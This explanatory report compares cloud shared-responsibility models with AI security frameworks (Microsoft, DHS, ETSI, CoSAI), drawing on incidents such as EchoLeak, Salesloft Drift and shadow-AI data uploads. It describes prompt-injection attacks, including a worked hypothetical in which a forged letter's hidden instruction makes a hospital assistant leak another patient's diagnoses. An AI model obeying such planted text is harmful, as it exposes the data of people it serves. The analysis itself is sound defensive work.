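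The cost is still in dispute. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports that Salesloft and one of its customers, the software company AppFolio, both faced a proposed class action in October 2025. A deploying organisation can evidently be sued over a supplier's break-in.

### Serviceaide and Catholic Health

Serviceaide sells AI-based support software and worked for Catholic Health, a group of hospitals and nursing homes around Buffalo, New York. From 19 September to 5 November 2024, one of Serviceaide's databases of Catholic Health patients was exposed to the public. It may have included names, Social Security numbers, diagnoses, prescriptions, and email addresses with passwords. Serviceaide told patients in its *Notice of Security Incident* (2025) that it had found no evidence that the data was copied but could not rule it out.

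The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Pays $1.8 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation* describes an intruder in Serviceaide's network, but the letter describes a database that was mistakenly made public. The letter is closer to the event and more likely to be right. If so, ordinary care with the database's settings would have prevented the exposure. Catholic Health could have sent less data or asked for proof of regular checks, but it probably had no practical way to monitor its supplier's servers.

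Serviceaide itself secured the database, reported the incident to the government and wrote to the patients. It learned of the problem on 15 November 2024 and dated its letters 9 May 2025, almost six months later. An outside firm spent most of that time identifying whose records were in the database, and finished in March.

About 483,000 patients were affected. Eleven class actions followed, and Serviceaide agreed to pay $1.8 million, less than $4 per patient before lawyers' fees, while denying wrongdoing. Patients with documented losses could claim up to $5,000, and others could expect about $50. At $50 each, the whole fund would cover 36,000 people, or about 7% of those affected, so payments that large are possible only if most patients never file a claim.

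### Files that staff uploaded

Several real incidents in 2026 resembled the example of a nurse pasting a discharge summary into a public chatbot. The best documented happened at Community Bank in Pennsylvania. On 5 May the bank discovered that someone inside it had put customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth into an unauthorised AI application. Two days later its parent company, CB Financial Services, judged the incident material, meaning important enough that investors should know about it. The company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 11 May with the Securities and Exchange Commission (the American stock market regulator), gives the volume and sensitivity of the data as the reason. It adds that the bank's operations continued as normal and that the company expected no material effect on its finances.

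Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, identifies this as the first such filing about a cyber incident caused by an unauthorised AI tool. The case is a confirmed loss because the data reached a company with no right to it, although nobody has reported misuse. The bank could have prevented it, or at least made it less likely, with software that detects and blocks uploads of sensitive data. The AI vendor could do little until the bank contacted it. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reports the bank's statement that it did so in time to keep the customers' details out of any model's training. The bank was fortunate, because this depended on how soon the vendor used people's inputs for training.

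The bank had to notify customers and regulators and pay for the investigation. Wilson Sonsini notes that several law firms had already announced inquiries on behalf of customers. In some American states, customers can claim a fixed sum for such a breach without proving harm.

Hospitals have reported similar mistakes. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a Californian hospital group, told patients that a file from an approved research study had been sent to an outside AI platform by mistake on 25 May. The file may have included birth dates, record numbers and notes on orthopaedic care, and the group asked the platform to delete it. In October, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients and offered them credit monitoring after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved tool (Diaz, 2026). A breach at an Ontario hospital involved an AI transcription tool.

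Some health systems now try to stop such uploads automatically. USA Health tells its staff that it blocks uploads from its own machines to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini if they appear to contain patient data. Patient data that the block doesn't recognize can still get through.

### Who repaired, who told, who paid

Except in the Community Bank case, repairs depended mainly on the supplier that ran the faulty software. Deploying organisations had more influence beforehand, when they chose how much data the supplier or tool could access.

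| Case and label | What failed | Who could have prevented it | Who repaired it | Who told those affected | Who bore the known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak: researcher demonstration | the model and three safeguards | Microsoft | Microsoft | no known victims; Microsoft and Aim published the flaw | Microsoft |
| Copilot labels: exposure | code that should have enforced labels | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft contacted affected users | not public |
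| Salesloft Drift: confirmed loss | protection of customers' tokens | Salesloft; customers could have limited the loss | Salesloft and Salesforce, then each customer | suppliers told customers, who told their own customers | Salesloft and its customers |
| Serviceaide: exposure | database settings | Serviceaide | Serviceaide | Serviceaide | Serviceaide, $1.8 million; patients' losses unknown |
| Community Bank: confirmed loss | control over staff uploads | the bank | the bank, with the AI vendor | the bank | the bank |

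Model developers hardly appear in the table. Better model training might have made EchoLeak harder to exploit, but it would not have helped in the other four cases.

### "It's not our problem"

Microsoft accepted EchoLeak as its own flaw without any public argument. It listed the flaw in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 7.5 listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

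Other researchers met a very different reception, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*. When they reported flaws that let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or corrupt an assistant's memory, AI vendors "almost universally" answered "It's not our problem." The article names neither the vendors nor the individual flaws, so readers cannot check whether the refusals were reasonable. Its author works for the security company whose researchers made the reports, and that company has an interest in presenting AI products as poorly defended.

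The same article gives the suppliers' reasons second-hand. The suppliers considered themselves responsible for the model's security and put prompt injection, website flaws, browser security and user error outside the scope of their security programmes. They classed some attacks as social engineering, meaning that the attacker had deceived a person rather than broken the software. The author concedes that this may be "technically defensible".

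There is a decent argument for a boundary of this kind. Vulnerability reporting programmes work best for defects that someone can fix, and nobody can fix prompt injection completely. If every new wording that worked against a model counted as a separate vulnerability, the list would never end. A developer that supplies only the model also does not decide whether a bank's agent can move money.

The argument is much weaker when one company supplies the model, the application and the channel through which data escapes. Customers could not have fixed ShadowLeak, for instance, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers. It is also odd to call an attack "user error" when the user only asked for a summary of her email.

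Suppliers seem more willing to accept a report that identifies ordinary software they can change. Amazon fixed a data leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft changed Copilot to strip certain links and images from incoming messages. Both fixes blocked a route for leaking data but left the model about as easy to fool as before. This pattern is based on a few published fixes, though, and refused reports rarely include enough detail to compare.

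The makers of the coding assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested drew a similar boundary by treating tagging a bug report as consent. If a supplier uses such a boundary to decide that a report is not a vulnerability, it has little reason to publish an advisory, so a hospital using the product may never learn that it should restrict the agent's access.

### A small and skewed record

Some cases become public because researchers publish the flaws they find, and others because American law requires companies to tell people when their Social Security numbers leak. A hijacked assistant that cancelled 50 appointments might lead to neither a published finding nor a required notice. The public record therefore probably overrepresents leaks relative to harmful actions by agents. None of the five cases involves an agent that changed a record or moved money without permission, but this is weak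 evidence that such events are rare.

Incident counts also depend on what the person counting regards as an AI failure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1070* records the Serviceaide exposure as an AI incident because the open database served the company's AI platform. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. The AI-generated summary in its *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) refers to privacy breaches, although Microsoft maintains that nobody saw information they couldn't already access.

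Several other incidents in 2026 involved AI, but not the failure of a model that the victim had built into its services. Attackers who may have used AI broke into Korean banks through loan agents' websites, and *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) attributes their success to lapses in ordinary security. *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (CBS News) reports that banks have detected agents acting inside customers' accounts, but these are the customers' personal agents, not the banks'. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports that developers' agents got into outside companies' systems during security tests that did not resemble normal business use. The victims had no contract with the developer that could have divided the security duties.

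For now, the five cases show that failures are possible and which company was able to repair them. We cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many assistants run without trouble or how many incidents stay private. They tell us even less about the computers that control a utility's pumps and switches, since all five concern office software or stored records. Better reporting may eventually fill some of these gaps. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

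## How does cloud computing divide security duties, and has it worked?

Cloud companies divided security duties with their customers long before banks and hospitals rented AI models. The large providers publish a shared-responsibility model, which sets out which security tasks belong to the supplier and which to the customer. Data thefts from Capital One in 2019 and from Snowflake's customers in 2024 tested that division. Both times, the attackers got in through settings or passwords that were the customer's responsibility, without breaching the supplier's own systems. But each supplier could have made the attack much harder with a protection that it later made standard.

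### "Of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning what it puts there and how it sets it up. A bank that rents a server does not have to guard the data centre, but it is at fault if it protects the server with a weak password.

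The division of security duties depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, such as Amazon's EC2, the customer gets a virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one) and has to patch and configure the operating system and everything that runs on it. With platform as a service, the supplier also runs the operating system, and the customer brings its own code or data. Amazon divides the work in a similar way for S3, its file storage service. With software as a service, the customer gets a finished application, such as Microsoft's Office 365.

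Simorjay (2017), in *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing*, a Microsoft white paper, follows seven kinds of task across these services. Combined with AWS's list, they look like this:

| Task | Infrastructure service | Platform service | Software service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarding buildings and hardware | supplier | supplier | supplier |
| Patching the operating system | customer | supplier | supplier |
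| Patching applications | customer | customer, for its own code | supplier |
| Network controls | both | mostly supplier | supplier |
| Identity and access | customer sets up accounts and permissions, on the machines too | both | both |
| Encryption of stored data | customer | customer chooses among the supplier's options | supplier offers it; customer configures what it can |
| Data classification | customer | customer | customer |

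Data classification stays with the customer throughout because only the hospital knows which of its files contain diagnoses. Identity is harder to assign because both sides have a part in it. Simorjay gives the example of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The customer decides whether to turn it on, and Microsoft makes sure it works. A supplier can therefore do its part while the protection goes unused.

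Simorjay also warns that many organisations wrongly assume that most security duties pass to the supplier when they move to the cloud. Customers' share of the work has recently grown. *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on data from thousands of customers of Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, reports that the median number of serious known vulnerabilities in a cloud service rose from 4 in February 2026 to 16 in November. AI models that are good at finding flaws caused much of the increase. AWS will not patch these flaws for a hospital that rents bare machines.

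### Capital One

In March 2019 a former Amazon employee copied millions of credit card applications that Capital One, an American bank, kept on AWS. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) traces the theft to a web application firewall, a program that screens traffic to a website. The bank had misconfigured the firewall, so an outsider could make it forward requests to AWS's metadata service, which gives a rented server temporary credentials for the customer's other resources. The attacker used this flaw to obtain the firewall's credentials, which let her list and read the files in the bank's storage, far more access than a firewall needs.

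Security engineers call this trick server-side request forgery because the attacker gets a server to send a request that she could not send herself. The technique was well known by 2019.

The theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Capital One. Most of the records were card applications, with names, addresses, dates of birth and reported incomes. The attacker also got about 140,000 American Social Security numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. The bank found out only in July, nearly four months later, after an outside researcher reported the faulty configuration. The government believes it recovered the data and has seen no evidence of fraud.

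The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), blamed the bank and fined it $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) faulted it for moving important systems to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and for correcting the problems too slowly. The findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), which the bank neither admitted nor denied, go back to about 2015. They include auditors' failure to spot numerous weaknesses and the board's failure to hold managers accountable for the ones the auditors raised. None concerns AWS. In February 2022 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a settlement of the class action over the breach.

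AWS told Krebs on Security that the cause was the firewall's configuration "and not the underlying infrastructure". That was right under AWS's published division of duties, in which the customer sets both the firewall and the permissions. Banking Dive reports a better argument from AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, who said that only customers know "what they intended with resources under their control". A publicly readable file could be a web page meant for everyone or a loan application exposed by mistake, and AWS cannot always tell which.

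That argument does not apply to the metadata service, because hardly any customer wants strangers to collect its credentials. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. In their letter, as CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports, they noted that Google had included mandatory protection against this kind of attack since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. In August 2018, seven months before the theft, a researcher had urged AWS to adopt similar precautions, according to CIO Dive's account of the letter. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC* concludes fairly mildly that Amazon "shares some responsibility". AWS called the letter baseless and replied that an attacker with so much access could have used other methods, which may be true but does not justify leaving this one available.

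AWS released a safer metadata service in November 2019. With the new version, software must first request a secret token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. By default, the reply containing the token expires after one step across the network, so it cannot leave the server. AWS argues in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* that this design is stronger than requiring a fixed label on each request, because attackers can often forge the label. The design may well have justified the wait, but AWS left the old version on by default, described it as "fully secure", and let customers choose which to use.

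Most customers did not choose the safer version. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration spotlight* estimates that as many as 93% of EC2 machines still did not enforce it in September 2022, almost three years later. AWS then began to change the default. Its *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) says that the quickest way to launch a machine from the AWS website would use only the new version from November 2023, and that newly released machine types would follow in mid-2024. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* reports that the share of machines enforcing it rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (2025) puts the share at one in two, with older machines lagging behind. Years of warnings probably contributed, and Datadog, which produced these adoption figures, sells tools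 that find such settings. Still, the slow start is hard to explain except by the default.

### Snowflake's customers

Snowflake stores and analyses large amounts of data for other companies. From April 2024, a group of criminals used genuine usernames and passwords to log in to its customers' accounts and steal data for extortion. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that malware had collected the passwords from computers that Snowflake did not own. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reports that some of the passwords were several years old, so changing them regularly would have helped.

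Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, found that the compromised accounts did not have multi-factor authentication turned on and that nobody had broken into Snowflake's own environment, according to teiss' *Cyberattacks on Snowflake customers more widespread than initially believed*. The affected customers included Ticketmaster and the bank Santander. About 165 organisations received warnings that they might be exposed, but that figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

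Snowflake's customers were responsible for multi-factor authentication, so formally these failures were theirs, much as at Capital One. But ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA* reports that Snowflake did not let administrators require it for all their users until after the thefts. Before that, a bank's security team apparently had to persuade each employee to enrol, or send all logins through its own sign-on system.

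Snowflake then moved slowly towards requiring multi-factor authentication. It made this the default for new accounts from October 2024 and promised to block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025, but missed that deadline. The revised schedule in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* set the last phase for August to October 2026, about two and a half years after the first known theft. In March 2026, Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) still said that password-only login "may be appropriate for certain use cases".

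Customers had asked for some of this delay. Many of the accounts belong to programs, which cannot read a code from a phone, so someone has to set up another way for each one to log in. Keboola, a data company that uses Snowflake, warned its users in *Action Required* that older password-based connections would stop working when the final phase reached them in September 2026.

### Did the line delay safer defaults?

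Making customers formally responsible for security probably contributed to AWS's delay in dealing with forged requests, though it was not the only cause. Changing a default also breaks customers' software. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare who criticised AWS for doing nothing about the requests, conceded to Krebs on Security that a fix could cause many compatibility problems. The supplier gets the complaints when software stops working, while the formally responsible customer gets the fines and lawsuits after a break-in, so the supplier has little to lose by waiting.

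Dividing duties this way does not force the supplier to wait before adding protections. Microsoft's 2017 white paper divided duties much as AWS did, and by the senators' account Microsoft added mandatory protection against forged requests that same year. Both companies were slower to protect file storage. Tafani-Dereeper notes that breaches of publicly readable cloud storage go back more than 15 years, but AWS began to block public access to new storage by default only in April 2023, and Microsoft's Azure in November 2023.

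Defaults now affect the security of AI services in the same way. Datadog's 2026 study found that Azure creates AI resources with long-lived access keys by default, and that 97% of organisations using these resources leave that setting unchanged. A thief who copies such a key can use it until someone cancels it. Only 17% of organisations using Amazon's Bedrock use its equivalent keys. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers keys that exist and the second covers keys in use. Still, Azure's high figure probably reflects the default more than deliberate choices by its customers.

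Google Cloud's reply to this kind of criticism is "shared fate". The provider still does not run the customer's systems, but it helps the customer run them safely by offering secure defaults, tested configurations to copy, and a route to cyber insurance. It does so because a customer's breach hurts the provider too, however their duties are divided. This is a sensible correction, since it focuses on preventing breaches instead of assigning blame. However, the name somewhat overstates how much the provider shares. A bank whose data leaks still answers to its supervisor, and shared fate does not itself oblige the provider to pay part of the fine. It also does not guarantee that customers follow good security practices. Datadog found that nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini models do so with long-lived keys. Snowflake's eventual rule is stricter because it requires customers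 to use multi-factor authentication, whereas they can decline the help offered under shared fate.

### What made the line workable

Dividing security duties in the cloud has still done a fair amount of good. Rich Mogull, whose company helps others secure their cloud systems, told Krebs on Security that he could make a business more secure, and more easily, in the cloud than in its own data centre, once its staff had learned the new skills. The division seems to have worked because the layers of a cloud service are separable, its controls behave predictably, and both sides can audit them. A language model is much harder to separate into parts, and its controls are much less predictable and much harder to audit.

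Layers are separable if one party can do its work without knowing the details of the other's. Amazon can replace a faulty disk without asking what the bank stores on it, and a bank's bad firewall setting does not damage Amazon's machines. The separation is never perfect. At Capital One, a mistake in the customer's layer led to a serious breach partly because of how a service in Amazon's layer handed out credentials. Engineers could fix that by redesigning the service, but nobody has found a comparable fix for prompt injection, which lets a letter in the hospital's files change how the developer's model behaves. And when the developer updates the model, the hospital's application may behave differently even though the hospital changed nothing.

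Predictable behaviour means that a control gives the same result every time. If a bank blocks public access to its storage, the storage rejects every public request. When such a control fails, as Copilot's handling of confidential labels did, the supplier has a bug to find and fix. But a model that ignores a planted instruction 99 times may follow it the next time without having a bug in the ordinary sense. This makes it hard to specify what the supplier has promised, or to tell afterwards whether it kept the promise.

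Auditing is a partial exception. Datadog could count the machines that enforce the safer metadata service because the setting is either on or off, and AWS provides a metric that shows when a customer's software has stopped using the old version. Customers can also rely on AWS's compliance documents for layers they cannot inspect themselves. A hospital can audit an AI assistant's permissions, accounts and logs in much the same way. But no setting shows whether the model will resist the next attack, so the hospital can only test it, and tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

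The cloud division of duties therefore still suits most of what surrounds a model, including the servers, the stored records and the assistant's account. It suits the model's behaviour poorly, but suppliers have begun to apply it there too. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility* makes the company responsible for the hosting and for "platform-level safeguards", and makes customers accountable for mitigating the risk of prompt injection. EchoLeak fits that division poorly because the safeguards that failed were Microsoft's.

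## How have these divisions been adapted to AI?

Microsoft, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the UK government and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) have each published a division of security duties designed for AI. None is legally binding. CoSAI published the most detailed one in May 2026, and a hospital could use much of it to decide what its vendor and the model's developer should do about planted instructions. But CoSAI does not always follow its own rule that each component has exactly one accountable party, and it leaves open who is responsible for the harm when several controls fail together.

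### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI service into a platform, an application and its usage. Whoever performs a task in any of these parts generally has to secure it. The platform runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application adds context, such as retrieved documents, to what the user typed and passes the combined text to the model. Usage covers what staff do with the service, as well as their training and access rights.

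As with cloud services, the customer's share of security duties depends on what it buys. A Copilot customer only has to manage how staff use the product and protect its own data, while a customer that runs its own application or model on Azure must also secure that application or model. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products because these require the least expertise. This is sensible for a small hospital, but it also promotes Microsoft's own Copilot, and a hospital that follows the advice can do little about a flaw like EchoLeak.

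Microsoft's scheme has no separate layer for the company that trained the model, even though some Copilot requests now go to Anthropic or OpenAI. Microsoft also calls for more emphasis on users' behaviour, because users strongly influence what a model produces. In indirect prompt injection, however, a stranger influences the output through instructions in a document the model reads, and training the clinician does not remove those instructions.

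### The Homeland Security framework

DHS published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as the first American AI framework specific to critical infrastructure. The framework proposes voluntary responsibilities for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, critical infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Its recommendations cover securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and impact.

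Cloud providers, for example, should check their hardware and software suppliers and encrypt customers' training data. Developers should test for vulnerabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks. A utility should protect its AI systems with strong cybersecurity controls and be open with the public about using them. These duties are reasonable but too general to settle a dispute over a hijacked AI assistant. Application vendors such as Epic have no group of their own.

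Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that the framework encourages government agencies to use laws and regulations to harmonise requirements and clarify incident reporting.

DHS developed the framework with its AI Safety and Security Board. Lincoln Daily News' *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* lists ten technology chief executives among the 22 original members, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS. Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum also had seats, and MeriTalk's *DHS Launches New AI Safety and Security Board* names members from civil rights and technology policy groups. Nobody on the published list ran a hospital, a bank, or a power or water utility.

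Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, expected the board's members to adopt the guidelines and persuade others to do the same. But DHS abolished the board effective 7 March 2025 (DHS, *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025), after President Trump ordered cuts to the federal bureaucracy.

The framework still seems to be formally in place. CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, still listed it among its *Partner AI Publications* in October 2025. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives its status as adopted in the entry *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*. The policy around it is less settled. DHS told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it had paused work on a national memorandum about protecting critical infrastructure and did not expect final guidance before June 2026. A utility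 can still use the framework as a checklist, but there is little sign that anyone maintains it.

### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary code that officials planned from the start to turn into an international standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote it with input from the National Cyber Security Centre and others, according to the AI Standards Hub. After a 2024 consultation that received 123 responses, mostly from organisations, officials added two groups to the code, "data custodians" and "affected entities", and a principle on retiring AI systems. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, wrote the accompanying guide, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

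The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the code into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). IoT Insider reports that national standards organisations approved it by vote and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards. In January, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) said that the UK would soon update its code to match.

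ETSI divides the AI supply chain into developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and affected entities. It sets out 13 principles, running from design to disposal, and states which groups 12 of them mainly apply to. Eleven of those apply mainly to at least two groups, while the other, on documenting data, models and prompts, applies mainly to developers alone.

A "developer" is anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, so the term covers both OpenAI and Epic. The most disputed boundary in the hospital assistant is between the model and the application around it, and this definition puts both sides in the same role. The term "system operator" covers both the hospital and a contractor that installs AI for it.

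The individual requirements are more useful than the roles. Developers who find a threat they cannot resolve, such as prompt injection, must tell system operators, who must tell end-users. Developers and operators must both limit an AI system to the permissions it needs to function. Operators must log what the system and its users do, and anyone who works with an outside provider must check that provider first.

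ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it only recommends several things that a hospital needs from a developer. The hospital must test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support, but the developer is only advised to share the findings of its own tests. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that the hospital get early access to a new model version so that it can check whether its assistant still works safely. Help during an incident is only a recommendation too, although ETSI advises the parties to write it into their contracts.

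### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI starts from three-layer schemes like Microsoft's. It adds a layer for information and one for the model's developer, and brings sector regulation into the usage layer. It also lists the evidence that each accountable party should be able to show:

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party | Examples of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business and usage | regulation, policy, staff training | deploying organisation | AI policy, risk register |
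| Information | data, access to it, unapproved AI tools | deploying organisation; model developer | privacy assessments, records of where data came from |
| Application | the product and its connections to other systems | application vendor; agent platform provider | safety tests, logs of the agent's actions |
| Platform | hosting and running models | platform provider; model developer | independent audit reports, safeguard settings |
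| Model provider | training and supplying the model | model developer | model card, results of simulated attacks |

An agent platform provider supplies the software for building and running agents. A model card is a developer's summary of a model's purpose, tests and limits.

Three of the five layers have two accountable parties. This does not by itself break CoSAI's rule, because the rule applies to components and activities, and a layer contains many of both. CoSAI's detailed tables list 17 components, each with exactly one accountable party.

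However, some of those choices are odd. CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for customising a model even when the application vendor does the customising. For data that staff put into outside AI tools, it makes the tool's supplier accountable and the deploying organisation merely responsible, though Community Bank's regulators and customers would presumably hold the bank accountable.

CoSAI also describes four operating models, or ways of dividing the technology between a supplier and its customer. Three are the finished product, the hosted platform and the rented machine. In the fourth, the agent platform, the supplier provides the system that coordinates agents and connects them to tools, while the customer sets the agents' workflows and limits.

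The matrix that summarises these operating models is hard to use because it gives applications on rented machines two incompatible labels. CoSAI marks the customer's part "customer-owned", which it defines as full accountability with no default controls from the provider, and the provider's part of the same layer "provider-managed", which means that the provider owns and operates it. CoSAI's separate task lists for each operating model are clearer, and a hospital would do better to start with those.

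### Accountability for the prompt

CoSAI assigns accountability for each kind of text in a prompt separately. In slightly shortened form:

| Text in the prompt | Rented machines | Hosted platform | Finished product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's input | customer | customer | customer |
| Standing instructions | customer | customer | application vendor |
| Retrieved documents | customer | shared | application vendor |
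| Agent's plans and tool calls | customer | agent platform provider | application vendor |
| Model's built-in safety instructions | model developer | model developer | model developer |

This is probably the most practical part of the framework, because it makes the parties discuss text that none of them fully controls. But the only entry marked "shared" is for retrieved documents, a main route for indirect injection. A team that builds its own assistant on a hosted platform should worry most about this text, yet the framework doesn't make any single party responsible for it.

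The hospital in the running example bought a finished product, so the vendor is accountable for retrieved documents. The vendor built that product on a hosted platform, where it shares accountability for the same documents with the platform's provider.

Who is accountable for a planted instruction also depends on how it arrives. The hospital is accountable if an attacker types the instruction into a message to the clinic and the message counts as user input, but the vendor is accountable if the assistant retrieves the same instruction in a letter from the patient's record. There is little reason to treat the two cases differently, because the text ends up in the same prompt either way.

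### More autonomy, more accountable suppliers

CoSAI sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5, which it adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. As an agent needs less human involvement, accountability for its behaviour moves from the customer to the suppliers:

| Level | What people do | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, no automation; L1, human-initiated | carry out or start every action | user or deploying organisation |
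| L2, human-approved; L3, human-supervised | approve plans, or actively monitor the work | application vendor |
| L4, human-on-loop; L5, full autonomy | handle exceptions, or review afterwards | application vendor and agent platform provider |

The evidence requirements grow too. At L2 and L3, organisations should test every quarter that people can override the agent. From L4, they should test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment, and regularly review the agent's permissions. L5 agents also need continuous monitoring, and simulated attacks at least every quarter.

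The hospital assistant spans two levels. CoSAI gives drafting documents for approval as an example of L2, so the vendor is accountable for how the assistant drafts replies. Nobody approves or watches its bookings, so they fall at about L4, where the vendor shares accountability with any agent platform provider.

Moving accountability towards suppliers makes sense where people have too little time or information to catch an agent's mistakes. It would be unfair to blame a receptionist for a booking she never saw. But the hospital often decides how much autonomy to allow, and CoSAI also asks it to classify the agent. The hospital could therefore make its suppliers accountable for more by switching off an approval step, without any change to their software.

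CoSAI partly deals with this by keeping the deploying organisation accountable for the limits on the agent and for deciding when people step in. It also recommends contract clauses that hold agent platform providers accountable at L5. Suppliers would have good reason to want such clauses at levels well below L5, so that a customer could not raise an agent's autonomy without their agreement.

### A planted letter in the hospital assistant

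Suppose an attacker with a patient account uploads a forged letter from another clinic. The letter contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to look up a second patient and copy her diagnoses into the comment field of a booking. The booking takes effect at once, so no clinician checks it, and the attacker reads the comment in the patient portal.

CoSAI works through a similar case, in which an injected instruction makes a customer service chatbot expose personal data from a database. The controls it assigns there translate to the hospital as follows, and the repairs follow from who runs each control:

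| Party | Task before the attack | Task after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | make the model resist planted instructions; publish its known weaknesses | test the letter on the model and improve its defences |
| Platform provider | keep customers' data and processes separate | supply its logs; check that no other customer's data leaked |
| Application vendor | check incoming text; block searches for other patients; keep free text out of bookings | close the route for every hospital that uses the product |
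| Hospital | classify its records; decide which ones the assistant may reach; prepare an incident plan | suspend the assistant's account; find out whose data leaked; tell those patients |

CoSAI says that accountability in its example "traces cleanly", which is true for some of these tasks. The platform provider's isolation is irrelevant here because both patients belong to the same hospital. The model developer cannot eliminate prompt injection, so it is mainly accountable for reducing the success rate and publishing honest test results. The vendor had the best opportunity to stop this attack, by preventing the assistant from opening a second patient's record while handling the first.

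Responsibility for permissions is less clear. CoSAI makes the vendor accountable for data access controls and the hospital accountable for defining which data the assistant may access. If the vendor's installation guide specified an account that could open every record, and the hospital granted it, each could reasonably blame the other. A separate table makes a third party, the platform provider, responsible for identity and access management, while the hospital remains accountable. ETSI gives developers and operators the same duty to limit permissions, so it does not settle the matter either. A workable split would have the vendor state the minimum permissions its product needs and the hospital grant only those, but the two would have to agree on this themselves.

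CoSAI could fairly reply that the rule still holds because its example names four accountable parties for four different controls. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, Chuvala (2026) defends the rule similarly. When one company runs an application and another runs the model behind it, he treats the application's uptime and the model's availability as separate activities, each with its own accountable party.

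This works well for outages, because a monitoring tool can usually show which service stopped. In the planted letter case, the patient's loss occurred only because all the controls except isolation failed together. If the parties can always split an activity until each piece has one owner, no incident can break the rule, but the patient then has no one to turn to. The hospital comes closest to being an overall owner because CoSAI makes it accountable for incident response, but it holds only part of the logs and cannot repair the model or the vendor's software.

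### Authors and adopters

CoSAI's members are mainly technology suppliers. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, IBM, Intel and PayPal as its leading founding sponsors, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among the other founding members. CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations by its first anniversary, according to its *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025). Meta became a leading sponsor in February 2026.

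The framework's named contributors include employees of Cisco, Intel and Meta, and its reviewers include people from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. No contributor lists a hospital, utility or bank as an employer, though several list no employer. PayPal, a payments company, is the founding sponsor closest to the organisations that would have to work under the framework.

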